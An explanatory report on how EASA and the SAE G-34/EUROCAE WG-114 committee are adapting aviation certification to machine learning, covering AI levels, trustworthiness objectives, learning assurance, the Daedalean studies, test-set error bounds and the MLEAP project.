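# EASA's AI guidance and the SAE G-34/EUROCAE WG-114 standard for machine learning in aviation

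## Why machine learning does not fit existing certification, and who is filling the gap

Machine learning produces software by adjusting the numbers in a mathematical model until the model reproduces a large set of examples. Aircraft and equipment makers want to use it for tasks that are hard to reduce to written rules, such as spotting other aircraft in a camera image or turning radio speech into text. A regulator has to approve such a system before it may carry passengers or help direct air traffic, and the established approval methods assume that engineers wrote down beforehand what the software should do.

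The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aviation products and drafts safety rules for the EU, set up an internal task force on artificial intelligence in October 2018. Since 2019, two standards bodies, SAE International and the European Organisation for Civil Aviation Equipment (EUROCAE), have worked on the same problem through a joint committee, called G-34 at SAE and WG-114 at EUROCAE. The committee is drafting a standard, ED-324/ARP6983, that applicants could use to show that a system containing machine learning is safe enough to approve.

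### Development assurance

A failure that could destroy an airliner should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. No test campaign can run that long, and wear statistics cannot predict software faults, because these are mistakes people made while specifying, designing or coding the software. Regulators therefore look at how the developers worked. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) defines development assurance as the planned and systematic actions that give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in requirements, design and implementation.

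The amount of assurance work depends on how severe the effects of a failure could be. Engineers first assess the safety of the whole system, then give each function a development assurance level (DAL), called an IDAL when it applies to a single item of software or hardware. Level A is for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, B for hazardous failures, C for major ones, D for minor ones, and E for those with no effect on safety. Two standards contain most of the method, ARP4754/ED-79 for aircraft and systems and DO-178C/ED-12C for software. Each has two numbers because an American and a European body both publish the same text.

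The system requirement for a landing gear warning might be that it sounds when the aircraft is below 500 feet and the gear is not down. From this the software team derives a more detailed requirement that the software read the height and the gear sensor, and switch on an output when the height is under 500 feet and the sensor shows the gear is not down. A programmer turns that into a few lines of code, and a tester tries 499 and 501 feet with the gear in each position.

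DO-178C requires traceability in both directions (*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, 2026). Every system requirement must trace down through software requirements to source code and test cases, and every piece of source code must trace back up to a requirement. The upward trace lets a reviewer find code that no requirement calls for.

The developer also checks coverage by running the requirements-based tests and recording which parts of the code they exercise. If some code never runs, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there. At Level C, the tests must reach every statement. Level B adds both outcomes of every decision, and Level A adds proof that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome on its own. Level D does not require coverage, which is one reason the least critical functions are the easiest place to try machine learning.

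### Where a neural network breaks the chain

The joint committee set out the problem in its 2021 Statement of Concerns, which SAE International published as AIR6988, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, and EUROCAE published as ER-022, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns*. The committee reviewed the standards for software, hardware and systems, on board and on the ground, to see whether a typical machine learning project could comply with them. It concluded that the existing standards are not adequate and that the industry needs new means of compliance, according to Warwick's summary in *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers from Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, makes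 the slightly milder claim that the traditional methods do not give enough confidence "on their own".

The first problem is writing the requirements. Suppose a neural network has to find the runway in a camera image. Engineers can write the system requirement, which might be to do this in daylight from three kilometres away. They cannot write the more detailed requirement that should follow, because nobody can state which patterns of pixels make a runway. Instead, they collect thousands of labelled images, and the training program adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until its answers match the labels. The data therefore serves as the detailed specification. Bezzecchi and colleagues list the sufficiency of that data as a separate item among the committee's concerns, since a gap in it, such as a lack of wet runways, can cause behaviour that nobody intended.

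Tracing fails next. In the landing gear example, a reviewer can point to the number 500 in the code and name the requirement behind it. A network may have millions of weights, and each can affect the answer for almost any image, so a reviewer cannot trace any single weight back to a requirement. Without that trace, developers lose the usual way of showing that the software contains no unintended function.

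Coverage fails in a stranger way, because it is too easy to achieve. A typical artificial neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results with a constant, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise:

y = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The program that runs the network repeats this calculation for every neuron, so a single image exercises every statement. The only real decision, whether the sum is positive, will almost certainly go both ways somewhere among thousands of neurons. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) cites an experiment in which one randomly picked input achieved 100% code coverage. A developer could meet the coverage objective with one test and learn almost nothing, because the choices that matter are in the weights rather than the code. The same paper finds that the companion objective,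 showing that tests cover the detailed requirements, is not achievable where the model itself expresses those requirements.

Engineers can also generalize from a test of ordinary software. If the gear warning works at 300 feet, it will work at 310, since the same comparison handles both. They cannot assume this of a neural network. In its first AI roadmap, EASA (2020) noted that a change in the input too small for a person to see may change the output. It also gave the example of a network that told wolves from dogs fairly accurately by detecting snow in the background. Accuracy figures alone would not have exposed that. A network with fixed weights gives the same answer to the same picture every time, but EASA's point was that people cannot easily predict or explain its answer to a new picture.

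Two more of the committee's concerns come up later in a project. Designers and users may be unable to explain an output, and the conventional systems around the network have to handle a component whose performance is probabilistic. Bezzecchi and colleagues add the practical concern that converting a network trained on powerful computers to run on small avionics hardware can introduce subtle differences.

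Much of the existing method still applies. EASA concluded in its second roadmap that development assurance still works for the intended behaviour at the higher level and for building the finished model into software and hardware. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* likewise finds that a developer can meet many of DO-178C's 43 verification objectives with ordinary reviews and tests. The gap is between a system requirement and a trained model, and both EASA and the committee call the work meant to fill it "learning assurance". EASA said in 2020, and again in 2023, that systems that keep learning in service are incompatible with current certification processes.

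### Rule, means of compliance, standard

EASA and the committee often use the same terms, but their publications differ in legal force. EASA's *FAQ n.19117* explains that implementing rules, which the European Commission adopts as EU regulations, bind everyone within their scope. An acceptable means of compliance (AMC) is not binding. EASA publishes it as one way to meet a rule, and an applicant who follows it is presumed to comply. Anyone may propose a different way, but must supply evidence that it meets the rule's intent.

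A standard such as ED-324/ARP6983 is not part of this structure. Engineers from companies and authorities write it by consensus, and its use is voluntary. It gains regulatory weight only if EASA recognises it, normally by naming it in an AMC.

RTCA, an American standards organisation, issued DO-178C, for example, in December 2011, and EUROCAE issued the identical ED-12C in January 2012. EASA recognised them in September 2013 through *AMC 20-115C*. EASA released the current version, *AMC 20-115D* (2017), at the same time as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) released a matching circular, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017). Both texts are voluntary, but an applicant who departs from EASA's AMC must show an equivalent level of software safety and get EASA's approval for each product, and an applicant who chooses the FAA circular's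 method must follow it in all applicable respects.

EASA sits on the joint committee and has said it wants the standard to be consistent with its own guidance. It can influence the text but does not control it, and it will decide for itself whether to recognise the standard. Bezzecchi and colleagues report its conditions: the standard must serve air traffic systems as well as aircraft, cover machine learning components from end to end, and reflect a wide range of industry practice. They also report that EASA is worried about timing, since it would like to refer to the standard in its new AI rules. Recognition could come too late for that if it takes as long as it did for ED-12C.

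Applicants have not had to wait for this work to finish. EASA can attach special conditions to a project, which are technical requirements that bind the applicant, and it published the first of these for machine learning in April 2022. The content of these conditions comes from EASA's concept papers, which set out what it expects of AI applicants until binding rules exist.

### The two roadmaps

EASA planned this work in two roadmaps, dated February 2020 and May 2023. Both have the same five aims: a framework for trustworthy AI centred on people, a leading role for EASA, support for European industry, a research agenda, and a contribution to EU policy on AI. Some of the wording changed in 2023, when EASA's goal of being a leading "certification" authority for AI became that of being a leading "oversight" authority. Both roadmaps also have the same three phases: exploration and first guidance,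 consolidation, and "pushing barriers". Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* dates the consolidation phase to 2024–2027.

EASA's Roadmap 1.0 concentrated on machine learning, and Roadmap 2.0 added statistical methods and systems that reason from written rules or stored knowledge. EASA said it included these older techniques because aviation's safety standards were pushing some applicants back towards them.

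The dates also moved, but not all by the same amount. EASA sorts applications into Level 1 (assistance to a human), Level 2 (human-AI teaming) and Level 3 (advanced automation).

| Milestone | Roadmap 1.0 | Roadmap 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| First guidance, Level 1 | 2021 | 2021 (already out) |
| First guidance, Level 2 | 2022 | 2023 |
| First guidance, Level 3 | 2024 | 2025 |
| Final guidance, Levels 1 and 2 | 2026 | 2026 |
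| Final guidance, Level 3 | 2028 | 2028 |
| First approvals | 2025 | 2025 |
| Single-pilot airliners | 2030 | 2035 |
| Autonomous airliners | 2035 | 2050 or later |

The last three rows are industry forecasts that EASA collected, and in 2023 it stressed that the 2035 date was not a formal target. These forecasts also slipped the fastest, with the expected date for autonomous airliners moving back by at least fifteen years in the space of three. EASA also wrote in 2023 that available technology could not adapt or handle uncertainty as well as autonomy would require.

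EASA published its Level 1 guidance on schedule. It had only a proposal for Level 2 ready in 2023, and the final text followed in 2024. The Level 3 proposal missed both of its target dates and came out in 2026. It is less clear whether the first approvals arrived on time. Guillaume Soudain, EASA's AI programme manager, said in October 2024 that the framework allowed a Level 1 certification in 2025 (Dubois, *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*). Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of that year. Both statements are forecasts and don't establish that an approval followed.

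The largest addition in Roadmap 2.0 is a plan for rules. In 2020 EASA thought the existing certification requirements for aircraft were open enough to admit machine learning if someone supplied new means of compliance and standards. By 2023 it wanted a dedicated set of rules, "Part-AI", with requirements for authorities, organisations and the trustworthiness of the AI. These would apply across aviation, and EASA would then adapt the rules of each domain to fit. The joint committee's standards would sit one layer below the acceptable means of compliance (AMC), which would refer to them or fill in what they leave out. EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025, and AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second would follow in 2026.

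The concept papers, from which those rules descend, appeared in this order:

- **December 2021:** Issue 1, the "first usable guidance" for Level 1 machine learning.
- **March 2024:** Issue 2, which refines the Level 1 guidance and adds Level 2. EASA had put a draft out for comment in February 2023.
- **June 2026:** proposed Issue 3, which adds Level 3, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and symbolic AI. EASA opened it to comment for ten weeks and described it as the last concept paper foreseen in Roadmap 2.0.

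## EASA's AI levels and trustworthiness building blocks

EASA asks applicants to classify an AI application by how much of a task people hand over to the machine. This classification helps determine which numbered objectives the applicant must meet. EASA groups these objectives into four "building blocks".

### Who decides, who acts and who can override

EASA's AI levels build on a model of automation that Parasuraman and colleagues published in 2000, which divides work into acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In Issue 2 of the concept paper (2024), EASA combines these steps with how much authority the end user (the pilot, controller or engineer working with the system) keeps. Authority is the ability of the user or the system to make decisions without the other's approval.

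| Level | What the system does | What the end user can do | EASA's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A: augmentation | Gathers or analyses information | Makes every decision | Cockpit display that detects traffic |
| 1B: assistance | Helps the user choose a course of action | Makes every decision | Adviser that proposes a diversion |
| 2A: cooperation | Acts, and may decide, under the user's direction | Checks every decision, can step in on every action | Automatic configuration for an approach |
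| 2B: collaboration | Takes some decisions and actions fairly independently | Can step in on every action | Virtual co-pilot |
| 3A: safeguarded automation | Decides and acts | Can override when an alert shows a need | Drones that one operator supervises as a fleet |
| 3B: non-supervised automation | Decides and acts | Nothing, as there is no end user | Fully autonomous flight |

A system moves from 1A to 1B when it supports a choice between courses of action, even if there are only two. It moves to 2A when it can carry out a decision itself.

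Levels 2A and 2B differ in how the user and the system divide tasks. In EASA's example of a descent, the system manages speed while the pilot manages attitude and trim. At 2A, the designers set this division in advance. At 2B, the pilot and the system can change it as they work, so they have to communicate and share an understanding of the situation.

At Level 2, the user must always be able to intervene. At Level 3A, the user can override the system only where safety or security requires it, and at Level 3B there is no user to override it. EASA considers accountability unchanged at Levels 1 and 2 because the user keeps oversight, but it expects that the transfer of authority at Level 3 will need separate treatment.

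The applicant classifies the system by the tasks it shares with the user and assigns the highest level the system can reach. Minor internal functions do not affect the level, so a camera that sets its own exposure is not Level 3 merely because no pilot watches the exposure. The level stays fixed in service, whereas the degree of automation in a cockpit can change from one phase of flight to the next.

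### Trying the test on three applications

EASA's Issue 1 (2021), which covered only Level 1, included a worked example of a visual landing guidance system, which uses a camera and a neural network to find the runway. Under the later test, the same trained network could serve in systems at three different levels. A system that only shows the pilot where the runway is would be 1A, and one that recommends landing or going around would be 1B. A system that continues the landing by itself at decision height, the point where the pilot must commit or go around, would be 2A, provided the pilot can still overrule it.

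Air traffic conflict tools also fall at different levels. EASA places a tool that analyses climb profiles for possible conflicts at 1A, and conflict detection and resolution at 2A. But a resolution tool that only ranked possible headings, and left the controller to pick one and radio it to the pilot, would fit the description of 1B. The applicant therefore has to settle the concept of operations (Objective CO-04), which describes how people will use the system and who does which task, before the level is meaningful.

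In the third case, a cockpit assistant suggests the next radio frequency, and the pilot accepts or corrects it. EASA gives this as an example of Level 1B, but the system is harder to classify if the radio retunes itself as soon as the pilot accepts, which saves only one button press. EASA writes that Level 2A includes automatic action on a decision the user has taken, which is hard to reconcile with its statement that a Level 1 system may act automatically without changing its classification. EASA tells applicants to assume the higher level when in doubt, which would bring in the human-AI teaming objectives.

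### How the AI level and the assurance level select the objectives

The AI level describes how authority is divided between the human and the system, and is separate from the assurance level, which depends on how bad a failure could be. A pilot using a runway display still makes every decision, so the display is only Level 1A, but if it showed the wrong position in fog, it could contribute to a crash. A system could also act entirely alone on a task where mistakes hardly matter.

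EASA requires the full trustworthiness analysis from every applicant and uses both measures to set the depth of the other three blocks. The AI level most clearly affects human factors. Existing interface guidance is enough at Level 1A, Level 1B also requires explanations for the end user, and Levels 2A and 2B add new objectives for working with the system.

For now, the assurance level also determines whether EASA will accept the application at all. The limit applies to the machine learning constituent, which is one or more trained models and the data processing they need. For supervised learning, which trains on examples labelled with the right answers, EASA initially excludes constituents with items at IDAL A or B. For unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, it accepts only IDAL D. EASA cites a lack of operational experience and of methods for showing compliance with the hardest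 objectives.

A diversion adviser built with supervised learning at Level 1B and IDAL C would be eligible. EASA would not yet accept a runway display built with supervised learning at Level 1A and IDAL B, even though it has fewer human factors objectives to meet than the adviser.

### What moved between Issue 1 and Issue 2

EASA kept the number of building blocks at four but redrew two of them, in line with its second roadmap.

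| Issue 1 | Issue 2 | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness analysis | Trustworthiness analysis | Same role |
| Learning assurance | AI assurance | Now includes explanations for developers and investigators, and data recording |
| AI explainability | Human factors for AI | Keeps explanations for end users and adds human-AI teaming, interaction, errors and failures |
| AI safety risk mitigation | AI safety risk mitigation | Same role |

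EASA split explainability between two blocks. It attributes the change to its work on Level 2, where it found that explaining an output to a pilot is only one part of making the pilot and the system work together. Learning assurance remains the core of the AI assurance block.

Soudain's *EASA Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* reports that the draft of Issue 2 drew 900 comments from 34 stakeholders. Industry accounted for 49% and airlines for only 4%, although airline crews are among the people the teaming guidance concerns most.

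### Trustworthiness analysis

The applicant first describes the system, its users and its tasks, and justifies the system's AI level (Objective CL-01). Safety, security and ethics assessments follow.

A trained model adds statistical uncertainty to the safety assessment. EASA therefore wants the applicant to define performance measures for the machine learning constituent, identify the sources of uncertainty, and analyse what happens when inputs fall outside the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions the constituent is designed for. The resulting risk should be no higher than with an equivalent traditional system.

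Objective IS-01 extends the security assessment to attacks specific to machine learning. An attacker might slightly alter an input to cause a large change in the output, tamper with the training data, or send the model crafted inputs to learn how it behaves. EASA notes that no protection has proved effective in every case, and wants systems to fail safely if a new kind of attack succeeds.

The ethics assessment (Objective ET-01) draws on a checklist for trustworthy AI that a European Commission expert group issued in 2020. The checklist has seven headings, from human oversight to accountability. EASA considers the questions on robustness and transparency covered by its technical objectives, and adds objectives on matters such as data protection, unfair bias and environmental impact. Under Objective ET-08, for instance, the applicant assesses whether users will lose skills because the system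 does the work, and plans training to prevent it. EASA expects stricter measures at Level 2B than at Level 2A.

Objective ET-02, the most sweeping, requires that the system bear "no risk" of creating overreliance or emotional attachment, encouraging addictive behaviour, or manipulating the user. No test could prove that there is literally no risk. EASA's suggested means of compliance is more practical. It separates acceptable reliance from overreliance, where the user can no longer oversee the system, and says tests should verify that users can perform this oversight. An applicant can check this, but a short trial may not show how attentive a crew will be after years in which the system has almost always been right.

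EASA also limits the scope of its ethics review. Objective ET-04 covers unfair bias only where it could harm performance and safety. Applicants should consider wider effects on jobs and democracy where these are relevant to safety, but EASA leaves it to other European or national authorities to assess their answers.

### Explanations for engineers and for users

EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information on how an application produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. The suitable detail and timing depend on who needs the information, since a pilot on final approach has only seconds to take it in, while an engineer looking for a fault can spend a week on one image.

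Objective EXP-03 requires the applicant to choose and document methods of explanation for engineers, certifiers and investigators. One method is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the output. Such a map might have revealed that one network was using snow to tell wolves from dogs. EASA calls its list of methods illustrative because they apply mainly to image recognition.

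Several objectives in the same group concern monitoring more than explanation. The system should indicate how confident it is in its output (EXP-04) and check that its inputs stay within the ODD (EXP-05). Its behaviour should also be recorded so that people can reconstruct it afterwards (EXP-09). Operators can use the recordings to supervise daily safety, and manufacturers can use them to notice when real conditions drift from those they assumed. An airborne system also needs a crashworthy memory for accident investigation.

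An explanation for end users has to help them judge whether a decision or action is appropriate (EXP-12). The applicant sets the level of detail (EXP-13) and the timing (EXP-15). If a system can lower the landing gear, EASA wants the crew to know before it does so, because lowering the gear changes how the aircraft performs. In an urgent situation, the explanation may come after the action.

This leaves a difficulty for Level 2, where safety depends partly on the user's ability to step in. The user may have to decide whether to override the system when there is no time for an explanation. EASA partly addresses this with what it calls latent explainability, in which training teaches users how the system works so that they can supply the explanation themselves. How well that works will depend on how predictable the system is. A convincing but wrong explanation could be worse than none, and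 although Objective EXP-17 requires explanations to be valid, Issue 2 contains no suggested method for showing that they are.

### Human-AI teaming

EASA's certification specification CS 25.1302 already requires flight decks on large aeroplanes to be designed so that crews make fewer errors and can manage those they make. EASA regards this as a valid starting point for Level 1. It found no comparable requirements for the design of air traffic equipment, so the new guidance has more to add there.

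Teaming begins with Objective CO-01, under which the applicant lists the end users, their responsibilities and expected skills, and whether they cooperate with the system, collaborate with it or do neither. At Level 2A the system should give feedback on its decisions and actions but need not hold a conversation. At Level 2B communication is essential. The virtual co-pilot in EASA's example uses natural language to discuss changes of plan with the pilot, so misunderstandings between them become a new source of error. EASA concedes that such teams involve a complexity "we are not able to fully comprehend as of today".

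### When assurance and explanation fall short

EASA accepts that applicants may not always be able to open the "black box" far enough to meet every objective on assurance and human factors. They may then have to address the residual risk through safety risk mitigation. For a runway detector, this could mean a conventional monitor that discards the network's output when it conflicts with data from other navigation equipment. This works only if something independent can detect a bad output, which is easier for a runway, whose position is on a chart, than for an unknown aircraft that only the camera has detected.

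### The 2026 draft and Level 3

EASA took comments on proposed Issue 3 until 12 August 2026. In September, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) still treated it as the latest version. EASA's consultation page offered the proposed text as of 5 December, and there is no sign of a final version.

The draft covers reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 operations, where, according to EASA, the end user may be remote or absent. The scale now starts at Level 0, which EASA (2026), in a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, defines as automated information gathering and analysis with no direct user interaction and no link to decisions.

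*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the draft's opening chapters, reports that EASA has renamed the human factors block "human-centred design" and now directs safety risk mitigation at automation with little or no direct human oversight. The post adds that large language models come into scope under strict limits on criticality. Applicants who show that a system makes operations safer overall could also claim a "net safety benefit". A governance board at EASA could then lower the system's required assurance level by one step, though never for the most catastrophic failures. In Issue 2, EASA had allowed no reduction for items inside a machine learning constituent.

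The legal difficulty at Level 3 is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI. In his 2024 slides, Soudain left a further level of autonomous AI, "Level 3C or 4", as possible future work if Article 14 allowed it. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes two kinds of oversight in the draft for Level 3. Under remote oversight, a person intervenes when the system raises an alert, so safety depends on the system detecting its own problems. Under delegated oversight, an independent technical system imitates the human overseer. EASA intends both to satisfy Article 14, but it is not at all clear that a machine standing in for a person counts as human oversight. EASA's list of questions for authorities to ask applicants includes who remains responsible under advanced automation.

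## Learning assurance, from the Daedalean studies to the concept papers

The AI level and the assurance level determine how much an applicant has to prove. Learning assurance is the part of that proof that covers the trained model. EASA defines it as the planned and systematic actions used to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. The machine learning constituent should then meet its requirements "at a specified level of performance" and have sufficient generalisation and robustness.

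The first half of this closely follows the definition of development assurance, but the kinds of error differ. In a learning process, an error could be a batch of mislabelled images, a data set with no winter scenes, or a test image that also appears in the training data.

A wrong answer from the finished model is not necessarily an error in this sense. The landing gear warning has to sound every time, but a traffic detector might be required to find 95% of aircraft at a given distance. The requirement applies to the whole constituent, so conventional software around the model can make up for some of its mistakes.

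Generalisation is how well the model performs on inputs not in its training data. Robustness is how well it maintains its performance under adverse conditions, such as a dirty lens or a deliberately altered image. EASA considers gaining confidence in these two properties the main challenge.

### The two studies with Daedalean

EASA worked out the concept of learning assurance with Daedalean, a Zurich company founded in 2016 to develop autonomous flight systems. Their first joint project, Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN), ran from July 2019 to March 2020. Its use case was the visual landing guidance system that EASA later used as an example in Issue 1.

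*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) lists three main results of the first project. It defined a "W-shaped" development process, examined how to guarantee generalisation, and proposed a way to include neural networks in a safety assessment. EASA called the generalisation guarantee "a crucial characteristic" of learning assurance. The first project treated that guarantee mostly in theory and paid little attention to the computers that train and run the network.

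The second project, from July 2020 to May 2021, covered those computers, explainability and a more detailed safety assessment. Six EASA employees and seven from Daedalean wrote the report. The use case was a system for detecting other aircraft, which was also one of Daedalean's products, so the company had a commercial interest in the findings.

A camera in the aircraft's nose takes 12-megapixel images, and conventional software cuts them into tiles of 512 by 512 pixels. The neural network draws a box around anything it identifies as an aircraft and assigns each box a confidence value. Conventional tracking software then links the boxes from successive images and drops those that don't persist. The network processes only one image at a time because Cima and colleagues recommend limiting machine learning to the smallest possible part of a system.

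They assessed the detector both as an aid to a pilot and as part of an autonomous aircraft:

| Failure | Pilot aid | Autonomous aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Detector fails and reports it | Minor | Minor, or hazardous if traffic is a threat |
| Detector fails silently, no threat | Major | Hazardous |
| Detector fails silently, traffic is a threat | Hazardous | Catastrophic |

The middle column depends on the assumption that pilots will stay as alert to traffic as they were without the detector. They may not, which is why EASA later set objectives on overreliance. The public report omits the fault trees and the assigned assurance levels for confidentiality, so outsiders can see which failures matter but cannot check how the network's error rate would support a safety case.

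Cima and colleagues doubt that a safety monitor can replace learning assurance, partly because the monitor may have to be as complex as the network it checks. Even a perfect monitor would only reveal the network's failures, not reduce them. Cima and colleagues prefer to check whether each new input resembles the data for which the performance guarantee holds, and they treat this check as an essential part of the system.

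They concluded that the two projects had covered every step of the W-shaped process and that companies could submit their first applications. They left open how to handle retraining after approval, how to scale the work to the criticality of the system, and how to treat unsupervised learning or models that adapt in service. The 2024 edition added an appendix on graphics processors, which run many neural networks but are hard to fit into existing avionics guidance.

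Daedalean also tried to get the traffic detector certified. In December 2021 its American partner Avidyne applied to the FAA for a supplemental type certificate, which approves a modification to an existing aircraft design. EASA was to validate it concurrently, according to Future Transport-News' *Behind the Scenes*, which also gives the application date. The pilots' association AOPA reported that the technology had passed two of four audits and that the third would start in summer 2025. Sponsored content published by AIN (2025) gave the target as Level C and the expected date as the end of 2025. The next major news was instead Daedalean's sale to Destinus, for 180 million Swiss francs according to ASDNews' *Destinus Completes Acquisition of Daedalean* (2026). There is no public sign that the detector has been approved.

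### The W-shaped process

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, which runs down from requirements to detailed design and back up through the tests at each level. For machine learning, the V becomes a W because developers produce and verify the model twice, first on the computers that train it and then in a form that can run on board. The outer ends of the W, where system requirements start and final verification finishes, remain conventional.

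The work begins with the requirements for the constituent and its operational design domain (ODD). EASA distinguishes the ODD from the operational domain, which describes the conditions for the whole system. For the traffic detector, those conditions included daylight, good visibility, a height of at least 300 feet above the ground and a roll angle of up to 60 degrees. The ODD has to be more detailed, since a team collecting images also needs to know how many pixels an aircraft may occupy and how clearly it must stand out. In one of Daedalean's images, a helicopter fills one of 12 million pixels, and the developers have to decide in the ODD whether the network should find it.

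They then collect, label and process the data, and divide it into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the weights, the validation set to choose between candidate models, and the test set to measure the final choice. Objective DM-07 requires them to verify throughout this work that the data meets its quality requirements, including completeness and representativeness. A complete data set covers every relevant part of the ODD, while a representative one also reflects how often conditions occur in operation. Completeness quickly becomes difficult to achieve, since ten conditions with five ranges each produce almost ten million combinations.

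Before training, the applicant specifies the model type, the learning algorithm and the performance measures (LM-02). The applicant also states which evidence depends on the training hardware and software, and qualifies both accordingly (LM-03). Objective LM-04 requires quantified bounds on generalisation, and LM-05 requires a record of the training results.

Developers next evaluate the chosen model on the test set and pass its failures to the safety assessment. The test set should play no part in choosing the model, and Cima and colleagues called the first study's wording on this point "somewhat misleading". Developers can compare several models on the test set, but doing so carelessly can invalidate the guarantee, because the results may overstate how well a model will perform on new data.

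The confidence values also need checking, because the tracking software may use them to decide which detections to accept. If the network reports 70% confidence on a large number of detections, about 70% of them should be correct, but modern networks often fail this test.

Converting the model to run on the aircraft can change it. Developers may store its weights with fewer digits (quantisation) or remove weights that seem to contribute little (pruning). Under LM-06 they document such changes and assess the effect on behaviour and performance. They then verify the converted model on the target hardware, where it has to run fast enough and within the available memory. They also have to show that the accuracy they measured on the training computers still holds.

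Finally, Objective DM-08 calls for an independent check of whether the ODD and the data sets were appropriate. By then a model exists, and its mistakes may reveal gaps in either. Cima and colleagues mention that the detector consistently mistook traffic cones for helicopters. A repeated error like this suggests that something is missing from the training data, whereas a single one might be noise.

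The FAA also worked with Daedalean on runway landing guidance to see whether the W-shaped process could satisfy the intent of FAA certification rules, as Future Transport-News' *Daedalean concludes joint FAA project on neural network based runway landing guidance* describes. The FAA could use the results to develop its certification policy.

### What a test set can prove

The guarantee in the Daedalean studies has a simple form. The true average error is smaller than the measured error plus a margin, ε, and the margin shrinks as the amount of data grows. One way to calculate the margin is Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages of independent samples. If each test image counts as either right or wrong, the guarantee holds with confidence 1 − δ when the number of images, n, satisfies

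n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

Suppose a runway detector fails on 2% of its test images, and its developers want a margin of one percentage point with 99.9% confidence. Then ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.001. The logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.91, and dividing it by 0.0002 gives about 34,500 images. With that many, they can say with 99.9% confidence that the true error rate is below 3%. Halving the margin would take four times as many images, while raising the confidence to 99.9999% would only double the number.

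When errors are very rare, the formula requires far more test images than necessary. It requires about 15 billion to show an error rate below 10⁻⁵ with 95% confidence, even if the model gets every one right. A direct calculation shows that about 300,000 are enough if the model makes no errors. If the true error rate were p, the chance of n correct answers in a row would be (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% for p = 10⁻⁵ and n = 300,000. One error raises the requirement to about 474,000 images.

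Both calculations require independent samples, but consecutive video images aren't independent. A camera that takes 30 images a second collects 34,500 in under 20 minutes, and most of them look almost the same as the one before. Suppose the images come from encounters with other aircraft that last 20 seconds each, or 600 images per encounter. If the network always succeeded or failed on a whole encounter, the test would contain only about 58 independent samples, and the margin would grow from one percentage point to about 25.

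The severity of the problem depends on the cause of the error. Cima and colleagues describe isolated errors, which a slight change in the image may remove, so the next frame could well be fine. They contrast these with errors that tend to continue from frame to frame because the conditions are intrinsically difficult or the training data covered them poorly.

Samples must also come from the conditions the system will meet, and even then the guarantee covers only average performance. Suppose 2% of test images contain a low sun, and the network fails on 40% of those but on only 0.2% of the rest. Its overall error rate is about 1%, but it misses two in five aircraft when a pilot flies towards a low sun. Developers therefore have to test parts of the ODD separately, with enough samples for each.

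A safety assessment also needs a failure rate per flight hour, not an error rate per image. A detector that reports once a second produces 3,600 outputs an hour. At one error in 100,000, it would make a mistake about every 28 hours, but the tracking software can compensate for a single missed image. Suppose instead that a dangerous failure requires five misses in a row, and that the detector misses one image in ten. The chance of five misses in a row is one in 100,000 if the misses are independent, but one in ten if they always occur together. To convert one rate into the other, developers need to know how errors cluster and how often there is another aircraft to miss.

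Researchers have also looked for bounds that use the training data, which would remove the need for a separate test set. But training selects a model because it does well on that data. A bound based on model size compensates for this by covering every model that training could have selected. In the simplest version, ln(1/δ) becomes ln(N/δ), where N is the number of possible models.

For a network with a million weights of 32 bits each, N is 2 to the power of 32 million, and its logarithm is about 22 million. With 34,500 training images, the margin is about 18. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is true but gives no useful information. Reducing the margin to 0.01 would take roughly 110 billion images. Real networks often generalise far better than this bound guarantees, and more refined bounds try to account for this using other properties of the trained network.

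### What the MLEAP project found

EASA commissioned Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis to research practical ways of meeting the hardest objectives. The final report of the two-year project, the MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), describes experiments on three aviation applications.

One application turned air traffic controllers' speech into text, with a target word error rate of 10% regardless of accent, noise and speaking speed. Another searched photographs of aircraft for lightning damage and dents, with a target accuracy of 95%. The third used neural networks to reproduce the lookup tables of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones.

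The MLEAP Consortium found a large gap between the usual technical measures and what industry needs from a system. These targets illustrate the gap, since a 10% word error rate counts a wrong "good morning" and a wrong altitude equally. The consortium also stressed that a 95% accuracy figure means little until someone has studied how the errors in the other 5% are distributed.

The consortium obtained precise generalisation bounds for moderately sized networks, but its bounds for deep networks were inconclusive. This is a difficulty for LM-04, because applicants want to use deep networks for tasks such as vision. The consortium also found that some bounds based on the size of a network's weights get worse as generalisation improves, so a developer who used one to choose between models could pick the model that generalises less well. It recommends adding statistical tests, simulation and error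 analysis. These can strengthen the case, but they don't provide the general bound that the objective's wording suggests. EASA acknowledges that some of its objectives may not yet be achievable with current technology.

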